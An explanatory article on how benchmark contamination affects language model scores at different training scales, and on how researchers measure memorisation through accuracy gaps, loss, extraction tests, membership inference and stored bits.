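# How training scale changes the effect of benchmark contamination

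## What the claim says, and three meanings of "large scale"

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains exact or near-exact copies of a benchmark's test questions. It can raise the model's score on those questions without improving its ability. How much the score rises depends on the model's size, how much other text it trained on, and how many copies of the questions the training data contains.

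A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "124M" model has 124 million and a "70B" model has 70 billion. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers usually measure progress by the cross-entropy loss, an average over tokens that falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct next token. In post-training, they then turn the model into an assistant by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement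 learning).

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. MMLU, one of the best known, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The questions that count towards the score form the test set, and developers try to keep it out of the training data for the same reason that a teacher doesn't hand out the exam beforehand. This is hard with web text because benchmarks are public and people quote them online, where web crawlers collect the quotations.

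### How a leaked question raises a score

The claim about scale comes from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, and their set-up shows the mechanism in a simple form. They used multiple-choice benchmarks, among them PiQA, a test of everyday physical sense. One PiQA item asks how to close a cabinet; the right answer is to push the door shut. The model never picks a letter. Instead the marking program appends each option to the question and works out how probable the model makes it. For the small models in the study, it averages over the option's *n* tokens, so that long options suffer no penalty:

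$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question},\ \text{earlier tokens of the option})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. (This is the cross-entropy loss on the option with its sign reversed.)

Suppose the question and its right answer appear together in the pretraining data. Training on that passage makes the answer's tokens more probable after that question. If the right option used to score −2.3 and the wrong one −2.1, the model got the item wrong. If the leak raises the right option to −2.0, the model gets the item right, though it may know no more about cabinets than before. If the right option had started at −3.0, the model would still get the item wrong after the same increase. The leak also can't raise accuracy on a question the model already answered correctly.

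A leak is distinct from its effect on a model's score. Bordt and colleagues searched their own web corpus for benchmark questions and found one about building an icehouse, followed by all four possible materials but no indication of which was correct. Such a passage counts as contamination under any text-matching test, but it may teach the model nothing about the answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models on made-up facts, each necessary for one test task, and compared the score on every task with and without the exposure. On database tasks, exposure added 3.2 percentage points for a 7B model and 10.7 for a 31B one. On Python tasks, the smaller model gained more, 7.2 points against 4.3. Some settings differed between the four cases, so the figures don't isolate the effect of model size, but they do show that it is hard to infer an effect on scores from the presence of a leak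 alone.

The contamination gap is therefore the quantity to watch. It is a model's accuracy on leaked test items minus its accuracy on comparable items held out of training, in percentage points. If a model gets 60% of the leaked items right and 45% of the held-out ones, the gap is 15 points.

### The claim as published

Bordt and colleagues, a group from the University of Tübingen and Bosch, published their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the abstract, they write that "minor contamination indeed leads to overfitting" when developers follow the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per model parameter. Overfitting here means a score above the model's real ability. But they also write that "even 144 times of contamination can be forgotten" once training data goes beyond five times the Chinchilla amount, and they call training on that much data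 "a regime characteristic of many modern LLMs".

The 144 is the number of times the same test item occurs in the training data. "Forgotten" means that the contamination gap had closed, that is, accuracy on the leaked questions no longer differed from accuracy on the held-out ones. Some trace of the questions could still remain in the parameters. The "five times" comes from a single 124M model and counts only the clean data that followed the leak. The leak fell between the first and the second Chinchilla amount, so the whole run had reached seven Chinchilla amounts by the time the gap closed.

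The scope is also narrow. All the leaks were exact copies of benchmark questions, with no paraphrases or translations, and all occurred in pretraining. The largest model had 7B parameters, and Bordt and colleagues note in their limitations that larger models need to be tested.

Shorter versions of the claim tend to omit these conditions. The plain-language summary of *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* on the ICML site concludes that "large training datasets provide natural protection against accidental contamination". *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports the finding that long training on abundant unique data can "mitigate or even reverse" earlier contamination. "Reverse" has to mean "undo" here, because the gap fell to zero but not below it.

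The plain-language version also leaves out what the dataset is large compared with. The paper's list of takeaways is more exact, stating that the effect can be zero if the data is large compared with both the model and the contamination. These are two separate ratios, each with its own measure.

### Data against model size: the Chinchilla multiple

The first ratio comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the split that gives the lowest loss. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should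 be trained on twice the tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and it beat the 280B model Gopher on most tasks with the same training compute. Training at about this ratio is called compute-optimal.

The Chinchilla multiple is the number of training tokens divided by the compute-optimal number for that size of model:

$$\text{Chinchilla multiple} = \frac{\text{training tokens}}{20 \times \text{parameters}}$$

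| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute-optimal tokens | Chinchilla multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.5T | 0.09 |
| 124M model | 124M | 2.5B | 2.5B | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 1.4T | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 15T | 1.4T | over 10 |
| OLMo-7B | 7B | 2.46T | 140B | about 17.5 |

Anything above 1 is overtraining, provided the extra tokens are fresh text. Developers do this on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained on far more data than the compute-optimal rule prescribes takes little compute to run, a benefit the rule leaves out because it counts only training compute.

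Overtraining is now the norm. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the parameter and token counts of 257 base models. The median model below 1B parameters had trained on 6,800 tokens per parameter, a Chinchilla multiple of 340. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter between 1B and 10B, a multiple of 52, and 210 between 10B and 100B, a multiple of about 10. These figures exclude mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

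Such counts include repeated text, though, and developers who run short of good data often train on it several times. If a typical model in the 1B to 10B group had been trained on all its data four times, its multiple in fresh tokens would be 13 instead of 52. That is still well above five, but the difference matters for a claim about fresh data.

The figure of 20 is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original estimates, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower when the data is of higher quality. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) warns that the rule came from a different model family, optimiser and data mixture, and may not fit models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Bordt and colleagues also trained their small models on FineWeb-Edu. It is safest to treat the multiple as a unit for measuring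 how long training runs are, and not to expect anything special at exactly 1 or 5.

### Data against the leak: contamination share

The second ratio is the contamination share, the fraction of all training tokens that are leaked test tokens. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model with 774M parameters, for which the compute-optimal amount of training data is 15.5 billion tokens. Ten thousand benchmark questions of about 50 tokens each, inserted once, total about 0.5 million tokens, so the contamination share is about 0.003%.

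The contamination share grows in proportion to the number of times the leaked questions are repeated. With 144 copies of each of those questions, the leak would fill 72 million tokens, nearly 0.5% of the data. A larger corpus lowers the share, so the single-copy leak would make up only 0.0003% of ten times as much text. Model size does not affect the contamination share, and the Chinchilla multiple does not depend on the size of the leak.

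### Three things that "larger scale" can mean

"Does contamination matter less at larger scale?" has no single answer, because people use "larger scale" for at least three different changes.

"Large scale" can mean more parameters trained on the same amount of data. GPT-3 had 175B parameters and the later MT-NLG had 530B, yet both trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. It can also mean more data for a model of the same size. Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Llama 3 trained on over ten times as many tokens. Or it can mean raising both together in the Chinchilla proportion, for example from a 1B model trained on about 20 billion tokens to a 10B model trained on about 205 billion.

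Bordt and colleagues ran a series of experiments for each of the three meanings. The table shows how the two calculated ratios change across model sizes and data amounts like theirs, with the same small leak of 0.5 million tokens in every run.

| Change | From | To | Chinchilla multiple | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same data | 124M on 7B tokens | 1.6B on 7B tokens | 2.8 → 0.2 | 0.007%, unchanged |
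| More data, same model | 124M on 5B tokens | 124M on 37B tokens | 2 → 15 | 0.01% → 0.0013% |
| Both together | 124M on 2.5B tokens | 1.6B on 32B tokens | 1, unchanged | 0.02% → 0.0016% |

Enlarging the model without changing the data lowers its Chinchilla multiple, because the model is trained on fewer tokens for its size. When model and data grow together, the multiple stays the same while the share drops about thirteenfold. Compute-optimal scaling would therefore soon make a fixed leak harmless if only the share mattered, but would make no difference if only the multiple mattered. The experiments gave a different answer for each of the three changes. The published claim's warning about compute-optimal training applies to the last row, and its finding about forgetting applies to the middle row.

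All three rows hold the leak fixed, but in a real web crawl, more text can bring in more copies of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that leakage might inflate some of the language-modelling results of their own model, Chinchilla, because it was trained on four times as much data as Gopher. The total amount of contamination can therefore rise with more data even where the amount per token falls.

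### Why forecasters need to know

Much of the evidence on the speed of AI progress consists of benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. It finds that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and extrapolates this trend to October 2028. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Anything that inflates the scores also affects the index, and Epoch AI cautions that models may have been trained on benchmark questions.

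This does little harm for some purposes, such as ranking models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, which they attribute to contamination having raised most of these models' scores by similar amounts.

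A forecast depends on the slope of the scores over time as well as on the order of the models. If contamination added five points to every model's score, the trend line would be five points too high but have the right slope. But newer models differ from older ones in size and data, and if the effect of contamination depends on those, the inflation changes from one generation to the next. If contamination adds two points to one model's score and six to its successor's two years later, the trend overstates progress by two points a year. If it adds six points and then two, the trend understates progress by the same amount.

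## How memorisation is measured, and how the measure shapes the result

Whether the effect of contamination fades at scale depends partly on what researchers count as memorisation. Some compare test scores. Others check how much probability a model assigns to a leaked text, try to get the model to recite it, or try to infer whether it was in the training data. These measures can give different results for the same model and text.

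### Accuracy and loss

For benchmark scores, the most direct measure is the contamination gap, which is the accuracy on leaked questions minus the accuracy on held-out ones. In one run by Bordt and colleagues, a 124M-parameter model correctly answered 48.1% of the questions it had seen four times and 42.2% of the held-out ones, a gap of 5.9 percentage points.

This measure has a ceiling. On questions repeated 144 times, the same model scored 96.5% and a compute-optimal 1.6B model scored 95.4%. On held-out questions they scored 42.2% and 52.1%, so the gap was 54 points for the small model and 43 for the large one. Both got nearly every leaked question right, but the large model had less room to improve, so its smaller gap doesn't show that it memorised less.

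The gap in cross-entropy loss can keep widening after accuracy reaches 100%. It is the mean loss on leaked items minus the mean loss on held-out ones, where each item's loss is averaged over all the tokens in its question and answer. The gap is negative when the leak has had an effect. If the means are 2.1 and 2.4, the gap is −0.3, so a leaked token is on average about 1.35 times as probable as a held-out one, and a whole 50-token item is about three million times as probable. Accuracy may still be unchanged if no right answer has become more probable than the wrong ones. This can happen because much of the text is the question itself, which a model can predict better without favouring the right answer.

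The test format also matters, because a leak that raises a score in one format can lower it in another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1B or 8B parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added, each up to 256 times. Some of the questions came from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun a sentence refers to. When these questions had leaked in multiple-choice form but the test asked the model to fill in the blank, accuracy fell as the number of leaked copies rose.

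### Reciting a text

Extractability is a stricter test. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with *k* tokens of context if it directly follows some *k*-token passage in the training data and the model reproduces it word for word when given that passage. The model must use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

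Measured memorisation depends on how much of the text the researcher includes in the prompt. Carlini and colleagues asked models for the last 50 tokens of each sequence and varied the length of the prompt. A 6B-parameter model reproduced the endings of 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Their sample deliberately included many heavily repeated texts, so the percentages don't describe the training data as a whole, but the comparison between prompt lengths is still valid.

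A model can also complete a text it has never seen, if the text is predictable enough. To see how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, which had trained on the texts the prompts came from, completed 40%, so most of its completions came from memory.

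Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, misses some memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. The test supplied 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether the model produced the next 50. The correct token was the most probable at every position but one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text, so the passage failed the test. But users rarely decode greedily. Sampling each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%.

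Their probabilistic version of the measure uses this probability directly. Call it $q$. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens under the chosen way of sampling. The chance of getting the passage at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$, so reaching a chance of $p$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

attempts. With $q = 0.162$, four attempts give a better-than-even chance and 14 give a 90% chance. Hayes and colleagues found that the greedy test underestimates extraction more for larger models and for texts with more repetitions. It can therefore understate the effect of scale itself, as well as the overall amount of memorisation.

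### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to infer whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is low. Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

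Suppose three training texts have losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9, and three outside texts have losses of 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. There are nine ways to pair a training text with an outside one. The training text has the lower loss in six of them, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, applied this to the 8B Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. ("Spiking" means deliberately planting test items so that the score can be corrected later.) On questions from three benchmarks, the loss gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55 for items that occurred once in the training data, 0.69 to 0.72 for items that occurred 16 times, and over 0.99 for items that occurred 64 or 256 times.

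Even the small excess over 0.5 at one copy may not all come from memorisation. For single-copy passages from little-read books, Wei, Godbole and colleagues measured 0.539 on the perturbed 8B model, but also 0.522 on the matching standard model, which had not been trained on those passages. The passages happened to be slightly easier to predict than the held-out ones.

Poorly chosen outside texts can distort the results much more. One earlier benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cut-off as training texts and later articles as outside texts, so a method could score well by detecting dates. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites a study of the Pythia models in which the results changed depending on how the researchers assembled the outside texts. Randomly assigning texts to the two groups, as in Hubble, avoids this problem.

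### Stored bits

The last measure counts how much information a model holds about its training data. It is easiest to apply to random strings, because nothing in them is predictable and any success at predicting them has to come from memory. A token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits to specify, so a string of 64 such tokens takes 640. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, each token takes only one further bit, or 64 for the string. The model has stored the other 576. In general,

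$$\text{stored bits per parameter} = \frac{\text{bits needed without the model} - \text{bits needed with it}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

summed over all the training strings. If a model with 160 million parameters stored a million of these strings equally well, it would hold 3.6 bits per parameter, which is about the capacity that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated for GPT-style models.

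For ordinary text, the first term of the subtraction has to be the number of bits that someone who knows the language but has not seen the text would need. Morris and colleagues call what the model knows beyond that "unintended memorization", as opposed to generalisation. The measure describes how much a model has memorised in total, so on its own it can't show whether the model has memorised a given test question.

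### Where the measures disagree

In the 8B Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in loss for Wikipedia passages inserted four times. When they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and asked for the next 100 word for word, a difference appeared only at 16 insertions. A researcher who used only the second test would have reported that the model did not memorise passages it had seen four times.

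In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested sequences from a published list of texts that the Pythia models can recite, meaning that a model given 32 tokens reproduces the next 32. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences failed, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. They suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the list. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and one wrong token fails the whole sequence.

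The strict test also detects memorisation late. Eichin and colleagues tracked 64 sequences that the fully trained Pythia-1B could recite and 64 that it could not. The average losses of the two groups separated within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the run. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at over 80% of positions in the first group, although many of those sequences still failed the 32-token test. The figure for the second group was about half as high, so much of the 80% is ordinary prediction.

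Membership inference and accuracy can similarly give different results. Membership inference on the 8B model was close to chance for test questions the model had seen once. Yet in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PiQA. The smaller corpus may explain part of the difference, but the two results would be compatible even in the same model, because membership inference classifies each text separately, while an accuracy gap is averaged over many.

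Suppose a leak lowers the loss on each leaked text by 0.1 standard deviations of the loss across texts. If the losses are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.53, which is nearly useless for judging any single text. But the difference between the average losses of 1,000 leaked and 1,000 held-out texts has a standard error of only 0.045 standard deviations. The effect is more than twice that, so it is statistically significant. An AUROC near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a leak had no effect on a benchmark score.

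*TRAP* (2026) argues that the measures share a common basis. Membership scores compare the log-probability of a text with a reference value, and the same score can be used in an attack or to measure memorisation. Extraction results also depend on the prompt, the decoding method and the number of attempts. On this view, much of the disagreement comes from where researchers set the threshold and how they prompt the model. This fits the Wikipedia finding, where each test gave a different result for the same passages in the same model.

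### Why memorisation can look absent or sudden

A test that requires many tokens to be right at once hides gradual change. Suppose that the correct token is the model's first choice with the same probability at every position, independently of the others. The chance of passing a recitation test is then that probability multiplied by itself once for each token:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance of passing a 32-token test | Chance of passing a 100-token test |
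|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 98% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 90%, it has got much better at predicting the text, but its pass rate on the 32-token test barely changes. When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the pass rate jumps from 3% to 72%. In real text the curve is less steep because errors cluster, for example at names and numbers, but the same effect occurs. If memory improves smoothly with model size, a plot of recitation against size can stay flat for several models and then rise sharply.

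Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists exact match, which most recitation tests use, among the measures that produce these sudden jumps.

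Not every jump comes from the measure, though. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text and tested how well models learned the facts. The amount learned rose abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both jumps remained when they measured the loss. Model size and the share of inserted text also matter for contamination, so a sudden change in a contamination study could be real, and checking the loss as well would show whether it is.

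Accuracy has a threshold for each item, but it usually changes more gradually than recitation does. Items differ in how far they are from that threshold, so a small increase in the probability of the right answers makes the model answer a few more items correctly, and a larger increase adds more.

### How many questions it takes to find nothing

"No significant gap" means that the gap was too small to tell apart from chance, and how small that is depends on the number of questions. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ questions, the 95% interval is roughly

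$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Bordt and colleagues used 10,000 held-out questions and leaked subsets of between 2,000 and 10,000. Their 124M model scored about 42% on the held-out questions. At that accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.0 point with 10,000 questions and ±2.2 points with 2,000. The gap between leaked and held-out accuracy is less certain than either score because it combines the error in both.

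| Leaked questions | 95% interval for their accuracy | 95% interval for the gap to 10,000 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points |

An observed gap of two points would be significant with 10,000 leaked questions but not with 2,000. A gap of one point would not be significant with either number.

Bordt and colleagues ran into this limit in preliminary experiments, where inserting questions only once often produced a gap of one or two points, just within their margin of error. They therefore left single copies out of the main experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gap, they would have needed about 38,000 leaked and 38,000 held-out questions, but after filtering they had 44,000 in all. Their finding that a gap closed is therefore good evidence against a large remaining effect, but it doesn't rule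 out one of about a point.

Fewer items are enough when nearly every answer is right. With 200 items, the 95% confidence interval is ±6.9 points at an accuracy of 50% but only ±2.7 at 96%. Wei, Godbole and colleagues calculated beforehand how many items they needed and aimed for over 1,000 at zero copies and over 1,000 at one copy. At 256 copies, they typically used a tenth as many items as at one copy.

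These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and adding questions does not remove that variation. Wei, Li and colleagues note that the standard and perturbed Hubble models sometimes differ even on clean questions.

### One training run or many

Researchers can measure how the gap depends on the number of copies by putting all the copy counts into one training run or by training a separate model for each. Bordt and colleagues took the first approach. They divided the questions at random into subsets, held one subset out, and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. The Hubble models use the same design with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies.

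Training an 8B Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), so separate runs for the six copy counts would have taken about 46,000. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) extended the idea by running ten unrelated experiments, including one on benchmark contamination, in a single training run of a 1.5B model. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. The contamination gap was about 1 point at 4 copies and 19 points at 144, broadly in line with the earlier results from dedicated runs.

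The risk is interference, where training on one item changes the result for another. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test that continues training an existing model with different combinations of experiments, and found negligible interactions between their ten experiments. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one type of inserted text, and got the same results as when they inserted all the types together. Neither check rules out interference between questions from the same benchmark. In fact, the perturbed Hubble models did worse than their standard counterparts on WinoGrande questions that were not inserted into the training data.

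Using held-out questions from the same run as the baseline can overstate how much a leak raises the score on leaked questions. Suppose a clean model scores 60% on a benchmark. The contaminated model scores 65% on the leaked questions, but training on the leak has lowered its score on the held-out ones to 58%. The gap within the run is seven points, although the leak raised the score on the leaked questions by only five. Comparing the contaminated model with a clean twin, like the standard Hubble models, measures that five-point rise directly but requires a second training run.

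Using a separate training run for each number of copies avoids interference between copy counts and lets researchers compare the same questions with and without the leak, but it is the most expensive method. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that an extensive earlier study of this kind was limited to models with 124M parameters because pretraining from scratch is expensive. A cheaper compromise is to start from a partly trained model whose developers have published the rest of the run. Bordt and colleagues did this with OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, inserting whole benchmarks and using the original run as the clean comparison.

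When a finished model is too expensive to retrain, researchers can only estimate the effect of contamination after the fact. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues searched the training data of seven models for overlaps with 13 benchmarks. They estimated the gain from contamination by subtracting each model's accuracy on the questions without overlap from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions overlap, and a model gets 70% of those right and 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 56%, so the estimated gain is 6 points, although its accuracy on the two groups differs by 20 points.

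The estimate depends on what counts as an overlap. The researchers found that requiring matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, missed contamination that mattered. They preferred the thresholds that gave larger estimated gains because they assumed that the contamination worth detecting is the kind that raises scores. But the contaminated questions were not chosen at random. If the questions people quote online are also easier, the method will count their easiness as an effect of the leak, and picking the threshold with the largest gain could make that error worse.

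### Near-duplicate questions

Random assignment fails in one common case, when a held-out question has a close copy among the leaked ones. PiQA, for instance, has two items about closing a cabinet, and the right answer is to push the door shut in one and to shut the door in the other. If one of them leaks, a model may get the other right as well. This raises the held-out score, so the gap between leaked and held-out scores understates the effect of the leak. If a leak adds 15 points and a tenth of the held-out questions get the full benefit through a near-duplicate, the measured gap is 13.5 points.

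Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text contains the answer to another, in all seven benchmarks they used. They compared questions by length-adjusted Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) and dropped one question from each pair that was too similar. This removed 1,416 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions and 29,756 of the 33,410 in Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. The Social IQa figure overstates the number of real duplicates because the filter had to be very aggressive to catch them all.

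In the Hubble project, the duplicate filter failed on ELLie, a test of understanding sentences with omitted words. ELLie contains groups of items that share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These items passed the filter and ended up with different copy counts. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, but the perturbed models got over half of the supposedly unseen items right. Wei, Godbole and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how contamination depends on the number of copies.

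Near-duplicates can also make the gap look larger. WinoGrande questions come in pairs with almost the same wording and opposite answers. The perturbed Hubble models did worse on the partners of leaked questions than on unrelated unseen questions, presumably because they had learned the leaked question's answer, which is wrong for its partner. Including those partners in the held-out set would have lowered its score and widened the measured gap. Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this by using only one question from each pair.

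To check their filter, Bordt and colleagues compared a clean model with a heavily contaminated one that got over 97% of its leaked questions right. On 10,000 questions that neither had seen, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%. This rules out a large spillover from leaked to held-out questions, but each score has an uncertainty interval of about one percentage point, so the comparison could have missed a spillover of that size.

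## Why larger models memorise more from fewer repetitions

Most of the evidence on model size and memorisation comes from ordinary training text, not benchmark questions. The studies compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, so they show the effect of adding parameters without adding data. They measure both capacity, which is the total amount of information a model can store, and rate, which is how quickly it stores a given text, measured by the number of exposures it needs. A model could have enough capacity to store a leaked test set and still fail to learn it from two copies.

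### The early findings

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125M to 6B parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of sampled sequences that a model could reproduce by 19 percentage points, so a doubling added about six. The share also grew roughly in proportion to the logarithms of the number of times a sequence appeared in the training data and of the prompt length. The GPT-2 models used for comparison showed no such growth with size, so the larger GPT-Neo models must have memorised more.

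The 19 points come from the sample that over-represents repeated texts. On a random sample of the Pile, the effect was much smaller. The smallest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence 4% of the time when given the rest, and the largest did so 7% of the time.

*Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists several later studies that confirmed the trend with size, including one that counted near-copies as well as exact ones. But the amount of memorisation at a given size varies widely. Carlini and colleagues also tested the OPT models, whose developers had removed duplicates from a training set that only partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66B OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the 125M GPT-Neo model. Without access to the OPT training set, the researchers could not tell whether removing duplicates had prevented memorisation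 or many of the sequences were missing from the training set.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, describe the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in the literature on models reciting training text. They also give a reason for caution in applying that literature to benchmarks. When they trained models on documents about invented events, the conditions that produced word-for-word recitation did not always help the models answer questions about the events. Question-answering accuracy improved least when the training text was a structured list of the facts, even though the models saw those short lists more often than the longer documents.

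*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly models from 125M to 13B parameters memorise text during training, which recitation tests on finished models can't show. The researchers counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it most likely given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens, to get 90% of the tokens right, even when all the models used the same learning rate (the size of the parameter adjustments). Larger models also memorised more before their predictions on unseen text began to get worse, so overfitting didn't explain the difference. The researchers left the cause open.

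The one exception was among models trained to fill in blanked-out words. Smaller ones were faster to reach low accuracy, up to about 60%, but larger ones were faster to reach high accuracy.

Tirumala and colleagues also trained models once on a batch of new text, resumed normal training, and tracked how much of the batch each model still predicted correctly. The share fell quickly, then levelled off at a level they called the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, which they took to mean that larger models forget less.

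Neither result separates memory from general skill. A larger model predicts more tokens correctly even in text it was not trained on, so it starts closer to the 90% target and would have a higher baseline even if it had forgotten the whole batch. To separate the two, researchers need text that general skill does not help predict.

### Which texts a larger model adds

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether developers could use a small model to predict which texts a large one would memorise. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, and counted a sequence as memorised if it passed the 32-token recitation test.

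| Model | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised | Share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that it also memorised | Number memorised, relative to the 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because both percentages describe the same overlap. By that calculation, the 12B model memorised nearly five times as many sequences as the 70M model, with about 170 times the parameters. The larger model memorised almost everything the smaller one did. If a small model has memorised a text, a larger one trained on the same data very probably has too, but if the small model hasn't, we can infer little about the larger one.

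Early versions of the large model were not much better at predicting what it would memorise by the end of training. After 16% of its training, the 12B model could recite only half of the early sequences it could recite at the end. An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for this method, but an error in the analysis code caused them.

Eichin and colleagues have since improved on this by combining the loss on a sequence with measurements of how training updates affect it. In Pythia-1B, the method separated memorised from non-memorised sequences with 90.6% accuracy after 10,000 steps, about 7% of the run. But the model had memorised half of their test sequences, a much higher share than in a real corpus. If 1% of a corpus is memorised and the method is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text, only about one in twelve of the sequences it flags would be memorised.

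### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small GPT-style models, with up to about 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of random strings. The number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at a maximum proportional to the model's number of parameters. This maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for models with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the memory for each parameter increased capacity by only about 9%.

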